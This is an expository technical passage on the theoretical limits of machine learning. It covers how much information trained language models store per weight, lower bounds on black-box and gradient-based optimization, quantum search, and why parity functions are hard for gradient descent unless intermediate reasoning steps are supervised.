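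A version of the theorem still holds if complexity counts running time as well as program length, because flipping a guess takes almost no time. A predictor that learns to predict every sequence up to a given combined complexity must have about that complexity itself, but it can be long and fast or short and slow.

Legg applies the result to agents that learn from rewards, since they have to predict which actions will bring a reward. This is right for an agent that must succeed in every environment up to some complexity, because some of those environments reward correct guesses about the next symbol. The result doesn't set a minimum complexity for an agent with a narrower job. In *Evolution and the structure of learning agents*, Raj (2012) hypothesizes, without proof, that agents must start out larger to learn larger sets of goals efficiently.

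For a neural network, the predictor in Legg's sense is the training code, architecture and initial weights, before the system sees any data. These have a short description, because a small random seed generates the initial weights. Most of what the trained weights contain comes from the data, like the repeating string in the earlier example. The theorem therefore doesn't determine how large a trained model must be, and researchers have had to measure how much information such models hold.

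### How many bits trained models hold

A 16-bit weight can't hold more than 16 bits, and in practice it holds far less. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained language models on biographies of invented people. Each person had a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, which together with a pronoun come to about 48 bits. From the trained models' accuracy, they calculated the minimum number of bits the models must have stored. This was about 2 bits per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits lost nothing, while rounding them to 4 bits reduced storage to 0.7 bits per weight. At 2 bits per weight, a model with 7 billion weights can hold 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks.

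In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random sequences of tokens, the units in which language models process text. Each sequence contained 704 bits and had no pattern, so a model could predict it better than chance only by memorizing it. As the team added sequences, the total memorized rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. A model with 6.9 million weights stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 sequences. Using 32-bit weights instead of 16-bit raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight. Training may not find the best possible weights, so these figures are lower bounds on what the networks could hold.

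Newer measurements vary with the setup. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per weight for small models that memorized random labels, and *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 3.95 bits when further training adjusts all the weights of an existing model.

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) suggest in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* that language models may hold much more information than earlier estimates indicate. They looked for the smallest model that could memorize a set of random facts perfectly, and found that its width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. But their models had a table with a separate row of weights for every name, and in the largest experiment this table made up 99% of all weights. The facts in that experiment contained about 700,000 bits. The 4,617 weights outside the table could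 not have stored them all, because each would have had to hold about 150 bits. When every weight is counted, capacity leveled off at 2.04 to 2.19 bits per weight, close to Allen-Zhu and Li's figure.

A model may hold much less information than its capacity allows. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) found an upper limit on the information in a model by compressing a record of its training. A student model generates candidate training samples, a teacher model trained on real data selects among them, and the record lists only the selections. Anyone with the untrained student and the record can reconstruct the trained student exactly. The record is short when the two models make similar predictions. For language models trained on 20 tokens per weight, roughly the most efficient use of computation, the record took about 1 bit per weight, and this ratio fell as the models got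 larger. Larger models also needed fewer bits in total to reach the same accuracy.

### Where the bits come from

An untrained network contains only the information in its code and random seed, and training adds information from the data to its weights. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) uses this to estimate how much information a model can have absorbed.

The same fact gives a lower bound on how much information a learner must receive. The code, the initial weights and everything the learner receives determine the trained weights, if we count any random choices as part of the seed. The complexity of the trained weights is therefore at most the complexity of the code and initial weights, plus the complexity of what the learner received, plus a constant. If the trained weights contain B bits that the code and initial weights lack, the learner must have received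 at least about B bits as data, observations or rewards. A pass/fail reward carries at most one bit, so a learner with no other feedback would need at least 14 billion trials to acquire 14 billion bits, whereas text can supply several bits per token.

Training on text usually supplies far more than the minimum. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens (about 7 terabytes). At 3.6 bits per weight, the model can hold 3.6 gigabytes, about 2,000 times less. The limit on what such a model stores is its capacity, or how well training extracts the information, rather than the amount of text.

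The bound also leaves out anything the learner can compute for itself. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by playing against itself, with no human games. Its weights take up a lot of space, but the rules, the training code and a random seed are enough to regenerate them, so their Kolmogorov complexity is small. The rewards added no information, because the rules already determined who won each game. Regenerating the weights takes a great deal of computation, however, which Kolmogorov complexity ignores. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that this makes it the wrong measure here. They propose measuring the structure that an observer with limited computing time can extract from data, and show that computation can increase this quantity.

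Computation can't replace data for arbitrary facts, such as the founding year of a particular museum. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked language models 1,400 factual questions, many of them obscure, and compared 100 models with known sizes and release dates. Newer models showed no statistically significant improvement over older ones of the same size. The estimated gain was 0.0013 per month on a scale from 0 to 1. By one estimate, general capability per weight doubles every 3.5 months. If factual knowledge per weight had grown that fast, the gain would have been about ten times larger.

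## How many evaluations black-box optimization needs

The number of bits a search must gain sets a minimum on its queries, but the actual number depends on the landscape, or how scores vary across candidates. Computer scientists measure a landscape's difficulty by its black-box complexity. Doerr (2018), in *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics*, defines this as the expected number of queries the best possible method needs on the hardest problem in a class. The measure counts only queries, so it allows unlimited computation between them.

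The definition refers to a class of problems because a bound for a single problem would be trivial. A method that always outputs that problem's best candidate makes no error, as Li (2026) points out in *Lecture 12*.

### Strings of bits

Suppose the candidates are all strings of n bits, and one hidden string scores highest. The solution density is then 2^−n, so finding the hidden string takes n bits of optimization power, regardless of the other strings' scores.

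In the hardest landscape, the needle in a haystack, the hidden string scores 1 and every other string scores 0. Every query returns 0 until the searcher finds the needle, so a method that makes no random choices works through a fixed list of queries. If the needle is equally likely to be any of the N = 2^n strings and the list has no repeats, its average position is (1 + 2 + … + N)/N = (N + 1)/2, or 2^(n−1) + 0.5, which is 524,288.5 queries for n = 20. This is the no-free-lunch average for one good candidate. Random choices can't improve it, so any method needs at least this many queries on average to find its hardest needle. Querying the strings in random order without repeats matches this bound exactly. No hill climber, evolutionary algorithm or ant colony method can therefore solve this problem in less than exponential time, as *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory*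 (2021) notes.

The search is far easier if the score is the number of bits that match the hidden string. The searcher has to learn n bits, and each score is a whole number from 0 to n, so it carries at most log2(n + 1) bits. The searcher therefore needs at least about n/log2(n + 1) queries. With n = 20, four scores have at most 21^4 = 194,481 possible combinations, too few to tell 2^20 = 1,048,576 strings apart, so the searcher needs at least five scores to be sure which string is hidden.

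A typical score gives less information than the maximum, because most strings match the hidden string in about half of their positions. For a 20-bit string, the first score gives about 3.2 bits of information instead of the maximum 4.4. Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi showed in 1963 that order n/log n queries are still enough. Their method scores that many random strings, all chosen in advance, and with high probability only one hidden string fits all the scores.

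Most classic evolutionary algorithms take longer, on the order of n log n queries, according to *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory*. A simple hill climber shows why. It flips one randomly chosen bit at a time and keeps the change unless the score falls. When k of the 20 bits are wrong, each flip has a k/20 chance of correcting one, so the next correction takes 20/k queries on average. Starting with ten wrong bits, the hill climber needs an average of 20 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10) queries, or about 59. Testing the bits one after another would take at most 21.

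In the third landscape, the score is the number of correct bits before the first mistake. If the searcher knows the order in which the bits count, this is Silva's problem with a coupling width of 1, and it takes about n/2 queries. If the order is hidden, the searcher must also find out which bit counts next. It can flip half of the bits whose place in the order is unknown, see whether the score changes, and keep halving the set of candidates. Locating one bit among k takes about log2 k queries, so locating all 20 takes about 65, and the total grows as n log n. Afshani and colleagues proved in 2013 that the best methods need order n log log n queries if they can make random choices, and order n log n if they can't.

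Memory also affects the number of queries needed. Doerr and Lengler (2016) proved in *The (1+1) Elitist Black-Box Complexity of LeadingOnes* that a method needs order n^2 queries if it keeps only its best string so far and tries one replacement at a time. The hill climber works this way. Each query has a 1 in 20 chance of flipping the bit that counts next, and about ten bits need flipping, so it takes about 200 queries.

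A score can also give much more information than a count of correct bits. If a correct first bit is worth 1 point, a correct second bit 2, a correct third bit 4 and so on, the total shows which bits are right. The searcher can then score any one string, work out the answer from the total and submit it.

| What the score measures | Queries for the best method | Best method, n = 20 | Hill climber, n = 20 |
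|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole string is right | 2^(n−1) + 0.5 | 524,288.5 | 1.1 million |
| Leading correct bits, hidden order | order n log log n | between 11 and about 65 | 200 |
| Leading correct bits, known order | about n/2 | 11 | 200 |
| Number of correct bits | order n/log n | between 5 and 21 | 59 |
| Correct bits weighted 1, 2, 4, 8, … | just under 2 | 2 | 59 |

A problem that needs few queries can still be hard, because the query count doesn't include the computation between queries. Doerr gives the example of finding the largest group of people who all know each other. This problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. But a searcher can learn the whole network by querying every pair of people, which takes 4,950 queries for 100 people. The searcher can then work out the largest group, which may take exponential time, and submit it as query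 4,951.

### The oracle model

Arkadi Nemirovski and David Yudin developed the theory for continuous problems in the 1970s, and *Convex Optimization* (2014) still cites their 1983 book as an important reference. Here a candidate is a point with d coordinates, such as the d weights of a network, and its score is a loss, so lower is better. The searcher chooses a point, and an oracle returns the loss there. A more informative oracle also returns the gradient, a list of d slopes that shows how the loss changes with each coordinate. The theory concerns how many queries a method needs to get within ε of the lowest possible loss on every function in a class.

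Nemirovski and Yudin's lower bounds rely on a resisting oracle, which Nesterov (2012) explains in *Lecture 1*. Here the opponent in the worst-case proof answers each query as unhelpfully as the class of functions allows, and picks the function only after the method stops. That function fits every answer but makes the method's final choice a bad one. A deterministic method would have made the same queries and received the same answers if the function had been fixed from the start, so the method fails on it.

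The simplest case assumes only that the function is Lipschitz, meaning that its value changes at a rate of at most L. Let each of the d coordinates run from 0 to 1, and measure the distance between two points by the coordinate in which they differ most. Cutting every side into ten equal parts divides the space into 10^d cubes. The opponent answers 0 to every query. If the method's queries and final choice total fewer than 10^d points, at least one cube contains none of them. The opponent puts a dip in that cube, where the loss falls from 0 at the boundary to −L/20 at the center. The method's final choice has a loss of 0, so its error is L/20.

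With ten coordinates, guaranteeing a smaller error than that takes about ten billion queries, and each further coordinate multiplies the number by ten. The general lower bound is about (L/2ε)^d queries. Fawzi (2019) shows in *Topics in Convex Optimisation* that scoring every point of a regular grid takes at most (L/2ε + 2)^d queries, so no method can improve much on the grid.

Gradients don't help against this opponent, because the slope is zero everywhere outside the dip. Smoother functions are only somewhat easier. *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points I* (Carmon, Duchi and colleagues, 2017) cites Nemirovski and Yudin's result for functions whose first p derivatives change gradually. Even if the oracle returns all p derivatives, the number of queries grows at least as fast as (1/ε)^(d/p). With d = 1,000,000 coordinates, p = 2 and ε = 0.1, this expression equals 10^500,000.

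### Convex problems

Minimizing a convex function does not take exponentially many evaluations. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, as with a bowl. Every local minimum is then a global minimum, and the gradient at any point rules out half of the space, because the lowest point must be on the downhill side.

If the search starts within distance D of the lowest point of a convex function with Lipschitz constant L, gradient methods need order (LD/ε)^2 queries to get within ε of the minimum value, regardless of the number of coordinates d. If the gradient also changes at a rate of at most M, Nesterov's accelerated method needs only order D × √(M/ε) queries. With L, D and M equal to 1 and ε = 0.01, the two rates give 10,000 and 10 queries, ignoring constant factors. Both rates are the best possible when d is large. When d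 is small, other methods need only order d × log(1/ε) queries.

A simplified version of Nesterov's argument shows where the first rate comes from. Suppose a method starts at zero and moves only along gradients it has received, and let the loss be L times the largest of m coordinates. Each gradient involves only one coordinate, so after k queries the method has changed at most k coordinates. If m = k + 1, at least one coordinate is still zero, so the loss is at least zero. But the point with every coordinate equal to −D/√m is a distance D from the start and has a loss of −LD/√m. The method's error is therefore at least LD/√(k + 1), and an error of ε takes about (LD/ε)^2 queries.

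### Scores without gradients

A gradient contains d numbers and a score contains one, so we would expect a search that uses only scores to need about d times as many queries as one that uses gradients. This is true in many standard settings.

The searcher can estimate a gradient by scoring the current point and one a small step away in a random direction. The difference in scores divided by the step size gives the slope in that direction. Multiplying the direction by this slope gives a vector that equals the true gradient on average, but a single estimate is very noisy when d is large.

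In *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013) analyzed this method for convex problems in which each score depends on a random sample, such as a batch of data. With gradients, the searcher needs on the order of 1/ε^2 steps. With two scores from the same sample, it needs on the order of d/ε^2, and they proved that no method using two scores per sample does better. With only one score per sample, the randomness no longer cancels, and the searcher needs at least on the order of d^2/ε^2 steps. For d = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the three figures are 100, 100,000 and 100 million. The searcher can get back to the gradient rate by scoring more points on each sample, but it then needs about d scores per step.

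The gap can be wider than a factor of d. Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, studied strongly convex functions, which curve upward at least as much as some fixed parabola. With noisy gradients, the error after T queries falls as 1/T. They proved that with noisy scores it can't fall faster than √(d/T). Reaching an error of 0.01 therefore takes at least on the order of 10,000 × d scores, compared with on the order of 100 gradients. They also found that a searcher who is told only which of two points is better, and is sometimes told wrong, can match this bound's dependence on T.

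Noise is only part of the reason black-box optimization needs many evaluations, but this was hard to prove. An exact score is a real number with unlimited digits, and in the landscape with weights of 1, 2, 4 and 8, one such number reveals the entire answer, so counting bits gives no useful bound. For convex Lipschitz functions, the question stayed open until Kerger (2026) proved, in *Closing the Oracle-Complexity Gap in Derivative-Free Convex Optimization*, that methods without random choices need at least order d^2/log d exact scores to reach an error of a small constant divided by √d. Order d gradients are enough for the same accuracy. Kerger credits the AI model GPT 5.6 Sol Pro with solving the problem and provides a version of the proof that can be checked in Lean.

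*Near-Optimal Lower Bounds for Randomized Algorithms in Exact Value Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that methods that make random choices need about d × min(d, 1/ε^2) exact scores, apart from logarithmic factors. *Lower Bounds For Gradient-Free Convex Optimization And Convex-Concave Saddle-Point Problems* (Dorn, Dvinskikh and colleagues, 2026) covers convex functions whose gradients change gradually. It shows that, at moderate accuracy, the number of scores needed is d times the number of gradient steps Nesterov's accelerated method takes. Quadratic functions never need more than order d^2 scores, because about d^2/2 are enough to calculate every coefficient.

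### Stationary points

A neural network's loss is not a convex function of its weights, so none of these guarantees apply to training as a whole. Theorists often settle for a stationary point, where the slope is at most some small ε. Finding one takes far fewer evaluations than finding the lowest loss. If the gradient changes at a rate of at most M, each step of gradient descent lowers the loss by at least ε^2/(2M) while the slope is above ε. If the loss starts at most Δ above its minimum, there can be at most 2MΔ/ε^2 such steps, whatever the number of coordinates.

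Carmon and colleagues proved that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor without further assumptions, even if it uses randomness and has access to every derivative. If the second derivatives also change gradually, methods that use them need order 1/ε^1.5 queries. The best known rate for methods that use only gradients is about 1/ε^1.75, and the companion paper, *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points II* (2017), gives a lower bound of order 1/ε^(12/7), or about 1/ε^1.71.

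In training, each gradient is computed from a small batch of data, so it is noisy. Arjevani and colleagues showed in *Lower Bounds for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization* (2019) that finding a stationary point with noisy gradients takes order 1/ε^4 queries, which ordinary stochastic gradient descent achieves. In non-convex problems, the number of queries needed to average out the noise multiplies the number needed for the search, whereas in convex problems the two add. At ε = 0.01, noise raises the total from order 10,000 queries to order 100 million. An additional smoothness assumption lowers the exponent from 4 to 3.

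Having only scores further multiplies the number of evaluations needed. In *Joint Lower Bounds for Zeroth-Order Nonconvex Optimization on Euclidean Balls*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved that a searcher with noisy scores needs at least order d/ε^4 scores on some problems, even if it can score many points on the same sample.

A stationary point may be a very bad agent. A chess program that resigns on its first move, and would still do so after any small change to its weights, is a stationary point because its win rate has a slope of exactly zero. In the Lipschitz example, every point outside the dip is also stationary. For some problems, such as filling in the missing entries of certain matrices, mathematicians have proved that suitable stationary points are all close to the best solution. For large neural networks, the main reason to expect something similar is that training works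 so well in practice. The bounds on stationary points therefore limit how fast training can reach a stationary point, but they don't give a minimum number of evaluations for reaching a particular level of capability.

### Quantum search

A quantum computer can solve the needle problem with fewer queries. Lov Grover showed in 1996 that about (π/4) × √N queries are enough to find one good candidate among N. For 20 bits that is 804 queries, compared with 524,288.5 on an ordinary computer.

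The computer holds all N candidates at once, each with a number called an amplitude. Measuring the computer yields one candidate, with probability equal to the square of that candidate's amplitude. Every amplitude starts at 1/√N. In each round, one query flips the sign of the needle's amplitude, and a second operation reflects all the amplitudes about their average. At first, each round raises the needle's amplitude by about 2/√N, so after order √N rounds it is close to 1.

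Charles Bennett, Ethan Bernstein, Gilles Brassard and Umesh Vazirani proved that any quantum method needs on the order of √N queries. Suppose the computer makes T queries in a haystack with no needle. The squared amplitudes in each query add up to 1, so the average candidate receives a total of T/N over all T queries. If the needle is at a candidate that receives no more than this average, that candidate's unsquared amplitudes add up to at most T/√N, and the needle changes the computer's final state by at most 2T/√N. When T is much smaller than √N, the output is therefore almost the same as if there were no needle.

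If a fraction p of candidates is good, quantum search needs about 1/√p queries instead of 1/p. A target of b bits still takes exponentially many queries, about 2^(b/2). For the small language model Pythia 31M, p is estimated at one in 10^360,000,000, so quantum search over random weights would take about 10^180,000,000 queries.

### What a gradient costs

Training avoids the score-only bounds because gradients take little compute. In a typical language model, scoring a text takes about 2 FLOP per weight for each token, one for a multiplication and one for an addition. Backpropagation then applies the chain rule backward from the loss through every operation in the network, which takes about 4 more FLOP per weight for each token. Computing a gradient therefore takes about as much compute as three scores, however many weights the model has.

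For a model with a billion weights and a batch of a million tokens, computing one gradient takes about 6 × 10^15 FLOP. Estimating the same gradient by changing one weight at a time would take a billion and one evaluations, or about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, over 300 million times as much.

The score-only bounds, like the no-free-lunch theorem for search, don't cover backpropagation, because it uses the network's internal operations. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of Nesterov's work, describes a similar earlier case. The newer interior-point methods generally outperformed black-box methods on convex problems, although the black-box methods had matching lower bounds. Interior-point methods did not violate those bounds because they used the structure of each problem.

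The factor of d is a worst case, and engineers tune large pretrained models with scores alone when backpropagation would take too much memory. Training with gradients is still subject to the lower bounds for gradient oracles, including the exponential bound for finding the lowest loss. The advantage of gradients also depends on how much useful information they contain about the answer, and for some problems, such as learning parity functions, they contain almost none.

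## Learning parity functions by gradient descent

Parity functions are the standard example of a problem that is hard for gradient-based learning. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) describes one as a light bulb wired to k of n switches. Flipping any of these k switches always toggles the bulb, and the other switches do nothing. The bulb's state therefore depends on the parity of the k switches, which is whether an odd or even number of them are on. The learner sees examples, each consisting of a random setting of all n switches and the resulting state of the bulb, and has to find the k switches that matter. This problem is called sparse parity because k is much smaller than n.

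With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets of switches, so naming the right one takes about 14 bits. Twenty examples usually contain enough information to identify it. A wrong set fits all twenty with probability 1 in 2^20, so the chance that any wrong set fits is below 2%.

Finding the set that fits is harder, because a wrong guess gives no hint about which switches are right. Suppose the hidden switches are 1, 2 and 3, and the learner guesses 1, 2 and 4. The guess predicts the bulb correctly whenever switches 3 and 4 are in the same position, which is half the time. A guess of 10, 11 and 12, which has no correct switches, is also right half the time. A learner that only measures the accuracy of its guesses therefore has to try sets one by one, and needs about 9,800 guesses on average.

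### Statistical queries

Michael Kearns's statistical query model covers a much broader class of learners. The learner chooses any function of an example and its label, with values between −1 and 1, and an oracle returns the function's average over all examples, with an error of up to τ, called the tolerance. The learner can't see individual examples. Many common learning methods use only averages of this kind.

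Parities are hard for such learners because they are uncorrelated with one another. If we write each parity's value as +1 or −1, two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so their product averages zero. A query's squared correlations with all the parities add up to at most 1, just as a vector's squared coordinates along perpendicular directions add up to its squared length. Fewer than 1/τ² parities can therefore have a correlation above τ with any one query. For all the others, the oracle can return the answer it would give if the labels were random, so the learner can't tell those parities apart.

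Each query therefore rules out at most about 1/τ² sets, so T queries can identify the right one only if T/τ² is at least about the number of sets. That number is of order n^k when k is fixed. At a tolerance of 0.1, a query rules out at most 100 sets, so finding 3 switches among 50 takes at least about 196 queries.

### From queries to gradients

Each entry in the gradient of a network's average loss is an average over examples, so computing it amounts to a statistical query. Training a network with r weights for T steps therefore takes rT queries. Edelman and colleagues use this to prove a bound for gradients estimated to within τ. If rT/(τ²δ) is at most half the number of possible sets, then for some parity, the first T steps are completely independent of the answer with probability at least 1 − δ. Estimating a gradient to within τ takes about 1/τ² examples, so the bound covers the product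 of data, network size, training time and luck (1/δ).

For example, with n = 100 and k = 10, there are about 1.7 × 10^13 possible sets, so identifying one takes about 44 bits. If the network has 1,000 weights and its gradients have errors of up to 0.01, then for at least one parity, training has a 90% chance of making no progress in the first 86,000 steps.

The proof assumes an opponent chooses the errors, within the limit τ. Sampling and rounding errors aren't chosen by an opponent, so the bound doesn't cover every form of gradient descent. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, worked out when the bound applies. Let ρ be the precision to which the gradients are rounded. If the batch size is well above log(n)/ρ², gradient descent can do no more than statistical queries can. If the batch size is below 1/(8ρ), gradient descent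 on a suitable network can imitate any algorithm that learns from examples, including fast algorithms for parity. At ρ = 0.001, the first condition requires batches of well over a million examples and the second requires fewer than 125. The network in the second case is highly artificial because it has to contain a circuit that carries out the algorithm being imitated.

The statistical query bound also shows only that, for each method, some parity is hard to learn. A designer could build a network that starts out computing one particular parity, so the bound does not explain why ordinary networks fail even on the parity of all n bits. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) partly fills this gap. It proves that, for any fixed parity above a minimum size, gradient descent with small perturbations learns nothing useful on networks with one hidden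 layer of ReLU neurons (a ReLU outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise). For ordinary fully connected networks more generally, *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) lists as a conjecture that learning takes at least on the order of n^(k−1) steps, which researchers have proved only under specific assumptions about noise.

Parity can be hard to learn by gradient descent even when the loss has no bad local minima. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) studies the parity of all n bits on a tensor network, a model built from small multiplication tables arranged in a tree. The loss has no bad local minima, but it is extremely flat around some half-learned points. Moving a small distance r from such a point lowers the loss by at most a constant times r^(n/2 + 1). With n = 50 and r = 0.1, that bound is 10^−26 times the constant.

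### How ordinary networks find the hidden bits

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak, Edelman and colleagues tested how close standard training comes to the bound. They trained 15 kinds of network, including two-layer networks with 10 to 1,000 neurons and networks with a single unusual neuron, on problems with n = 10, 20 or 30 and k = 2, 3 or 4. Batch sizes ranged from 1 to 1,024, with fresh examples in every batch. They counted a setup as successful if, for at least one of four learning rates, at least 5 of 25 runs reached 100% accuracy on 8,192 test examples.

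Every combination tested succeeded within 100,000 steps. Transformers, the architecture behind language models, also succeeded, but only with batches of at least 16. The number of steps grew roughly as n raised to a small multiple of k, close to what the statistical query bound requires, although the exponent increased on larger problems. In most runs, accuracy stayed at chance for a long time and then rose suddenly.

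Several results rule out blind search as the explanation for the long plateau followed by sudden success. The starting weights had no preference for functions of few bits, so a random search through weights would have taken time exponential in n, whatever the value of k. About 1% of blind searches would succeed within the first hundredth of the average time, but Barak and colleagues saw no such early successes in a million trials. Training time depended mostly on the starting weights and very little on which examples the network saw. Widening the network eventually stopped speeding up training, whereas doubling the number of neurons searching in parallel would halve the time a blind search takes.

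The gradient contains a faint signal from the start about which bits are hidden. Suppose a single ReLU neuron has weights all equal to 1, inputs of +1 or −1, and a loss that decreases as the output becomes more correlated with the label. Apart from its sign, the gradient for weight i is the average of the label times input i, with the product counted as zero whenever the inputs sum to zero or less. If bit i is one of the k hidden bits, multiplying the label by input i cancels that bit and leaves a parity of k − 1 bits. Otherwise, the product is a parity of k + 1 bits. Small parities are more strongly correlated than large ones with whether most inputs are positive, so the gradient is larger for the hidden bits.

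With n = 51 and k = 4, the gradient is about 0.0011 for each hidden bit and 0.00007 for each of the others. Detecting this difference reliably takes on the order of ten million examples, but one accurate gradient is enough to identify all four bits. In general, the difference shrinks as n^(−(k−1)/2), so detecting it takes order n^(k−1) examples. Each example contributes to n gradient entries, so the total computation is of order n^k, as the lower bound requires.

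Training with small batches adds up this signal over many steps. Barak and colleagues found that the largest change in any weight since the start of training grew steadily while accuracy was still at chance. For one simplified network, they proved that the error is at least 49% for nearly all of the training time. A network can therefore make steady progress while its accuracy stays flat, but the search still needs at least as much computation as the lower bound requires.

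### Trading data for width

The bound applies to a product of resources, so a learner can make up for having less of one by using more of another. Edelman and colleagues tested this in about 200,000 training runs, using networks of 10 to 100,000 neurons and 100 to a million examples, this time reusing the examples throughout training. Wider networks needed fewer examples, succeeded more often and took fewer steps.

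Their theory explains the saving in data by treating neurons as lottery tickets. Suppose each neuron starts out connected to only s of the n inputs. The chance that these include all k hidden bits is about (s/n)^k. A neuron connected to all k needs only about s^(k−1) examples to identify them, compared with n^(k−1) for a neuron connected to every input. With n = 100, k = 4 and s = 20, about one neuron in 800 is connected to all four hidden bits, and it needs 125 times fewer examples. The network therefore needs hundreds of times more neurons to get this saving, so the product of neurons and examples goes up.

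The same changes sometimes help with real data. On 16 standard classification tasks using tables of numbers, wider networks generally did better, and some wide networks with sparse starting weights beat carefully tuned random forests, which usually outperform neural networks on such data. Edelman and colleagues call these results preliminary.

Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026) sharpen the tradeoff in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*. They measure a network's effective width, roughly the number of independent functions its neurons compute. A thousand identical neurons count as one. For a class of networks with nonnegative starting weights, they show that effective width times the number of examples must reach order n^(k−1), up to logarithmic factors, before the gradient carries any information about the answer. Once the hidden bits are known, a network with a number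 of neurons proportional to k can compute the parity, however large n is, so the network needed to find a solution can be much larger than the solution itself.

### Solving equations and changing the examples

If the labels contain no errors, Gaussian elimination finds the hidden bits quickly. Each example gives one equation in n unknowns, where unknown i is 1 if switch i matters and 0 if it doesn't. The label gives the parity of the sum of the unknowns whose switches are on. Slightly more than n examples usually determine the answer, and solving the equations takes order n^3 steps.

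| Problem | Possible sets | Bits to name one | Statistical queries needed at tolerance 0.1 | n^3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n = 50, k = 3 | 19,600 | 14.3 | 196 | 125,000 |
| n = 50, k = 10 | 10 billion | 33.3 | 103 million | 125,000 |
| n = 64, k = 32 | 1.8 × 10^18 | 60.7 | 1.8 × 10^16 | 262,144 |

The statistical query bound doesn't apply to elimination because elimination combines individual examples, which a learner that sees only averages can't do. Combining examples also makes elimination sensitive to wrong labels. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the sum of 25 equations is correct only 50.2% of the time.

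The bound also assumes that every setting of the switches is equally likely. If each switch is on a quarter of the time, the bulb's state is correlated with each hidden switch and no others, so for k = 3 a learner can find the hidden switches one at a time from several hundred examples. Amit Daniely and Eran Malach proved in 2020 that neural networks can learn parities from a distribution in which the hidden bits tend to agree with one another. *Data Shifts Hurt CoT* (2025) points out that such distributions reveal information about which bits matter.

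Structure in the inputs can make parities easier to learn even if nobody designed it to. Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel (2026), in *The Benefits of Temporal Correlations*, studied examples that arrive in sequence, with at most one switch changing between consecutive examples. The bulb changes exactly when a hidden switch does, so finding 3 switches among 50 takes about 92 flips on average. They proved that a two-layer network can use this to learn the parity from a number of examples nearly proportional to n, if its loss compares the change in its prediction with the change in the label. With large batches and standard losses that score each prediction separately, the order of the examples gives no such advantage. *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features* (2026) reports experiments in which many inputs reflect three underlying variables, and the label is the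 parity of those three. As the number of inputs grew, the number of examples needed stayed about the same.

Real data usually has structure of this kind, so the computation needed to learn parities from uniformly random inputs is a poor guide to how much is needed to learn from images or text. Natural tasks may still contain parts that resemble parity, but nobody has measured how much of the computation used in training goes to learning them.

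### Supervising intermediate steps

A learner can also avoid the bound if its training data include the intermediate steps of the calculation. A written sequence of such steps is called a chain of thought. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) arranges the k hidden bits in a tree. The first steps combine the bits in pairs, the next combine the results in pairs, and so on until one answer is left.

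With n = 64 and k = 32, a learner trained only on final answers has to find the right set among 1.8 × 10^18. An earlier bound that Kim and Suzuki use implies that the gradients for different sets typically differ by less than a billionth of the largest possible gradient. Adding the intermediate answers splits the problem into 31 separate searches, each for the right pair among at most 4,371. In the terms of Silva's analysis of program search, this reduces the coupling width from 32 to 2.

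Kim and Suzuki proved that a simplified one-layer transformer can then learn any such parity in a single gradient step, using slightly more than order n^2 examples. This requires teacher forcing, where the model is given the correct results of earlier steps in the calculation during training instead of its own. Without teacher forcing, log2 k gradient steps are enough (five for k = 32) if the model blocks later steps in the calculation until the earlier ones produce usable results.

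They also trained four versions of the model on 100,000 examples of 64 bits. The version trained only on final answers never did better than chance. A version trained on the intermediate answers without teacher forcing or blocking reduced its error on the early steps but still failed on the final answer because mistakes accumulated. The other two versions solved the problem.

With worked steps, each example in the 32-bit problem comes with 31 labels instead of one, and whoever writes the extra labels must already know which bits to combine. This shifts the work of discovering the procedure from the learner to whoever produces the data. People have often done that work already, for example when they wrote down how to do long multiplication.

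Transformers can learn parity even when worked solutions are rare in the training data. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to compute the parity of all 50 input bits. A quarter of the training examples contained the full working and the rest only the answer. After about 10 million examples, the models' most likely answers were still no better than chance. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers then raised accuracy to 100% after a small number of further examples.

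The models had learned to do the working correctly, but they showed it only a quarter of the time and guessed otherwise. The working starts with the value of the first bit, and a short answer without working matches that value half the time. If a share c of examples contain working, a model that always picks the most likely next symbol will continue the working after the first symbol only if c is greater than (1 − c)/2, or one third. Rewarding correct answers raises c, because worked answers are always right and guesses are right half the time. If c starts at 25%, worked answers make up 40% of the correct ones, so one round of keeping only correct answers raises c above one third. If only one answer in a thousand contained working, nine rounds would be enough, since each round doubles the ratio of worked answers to guesses.

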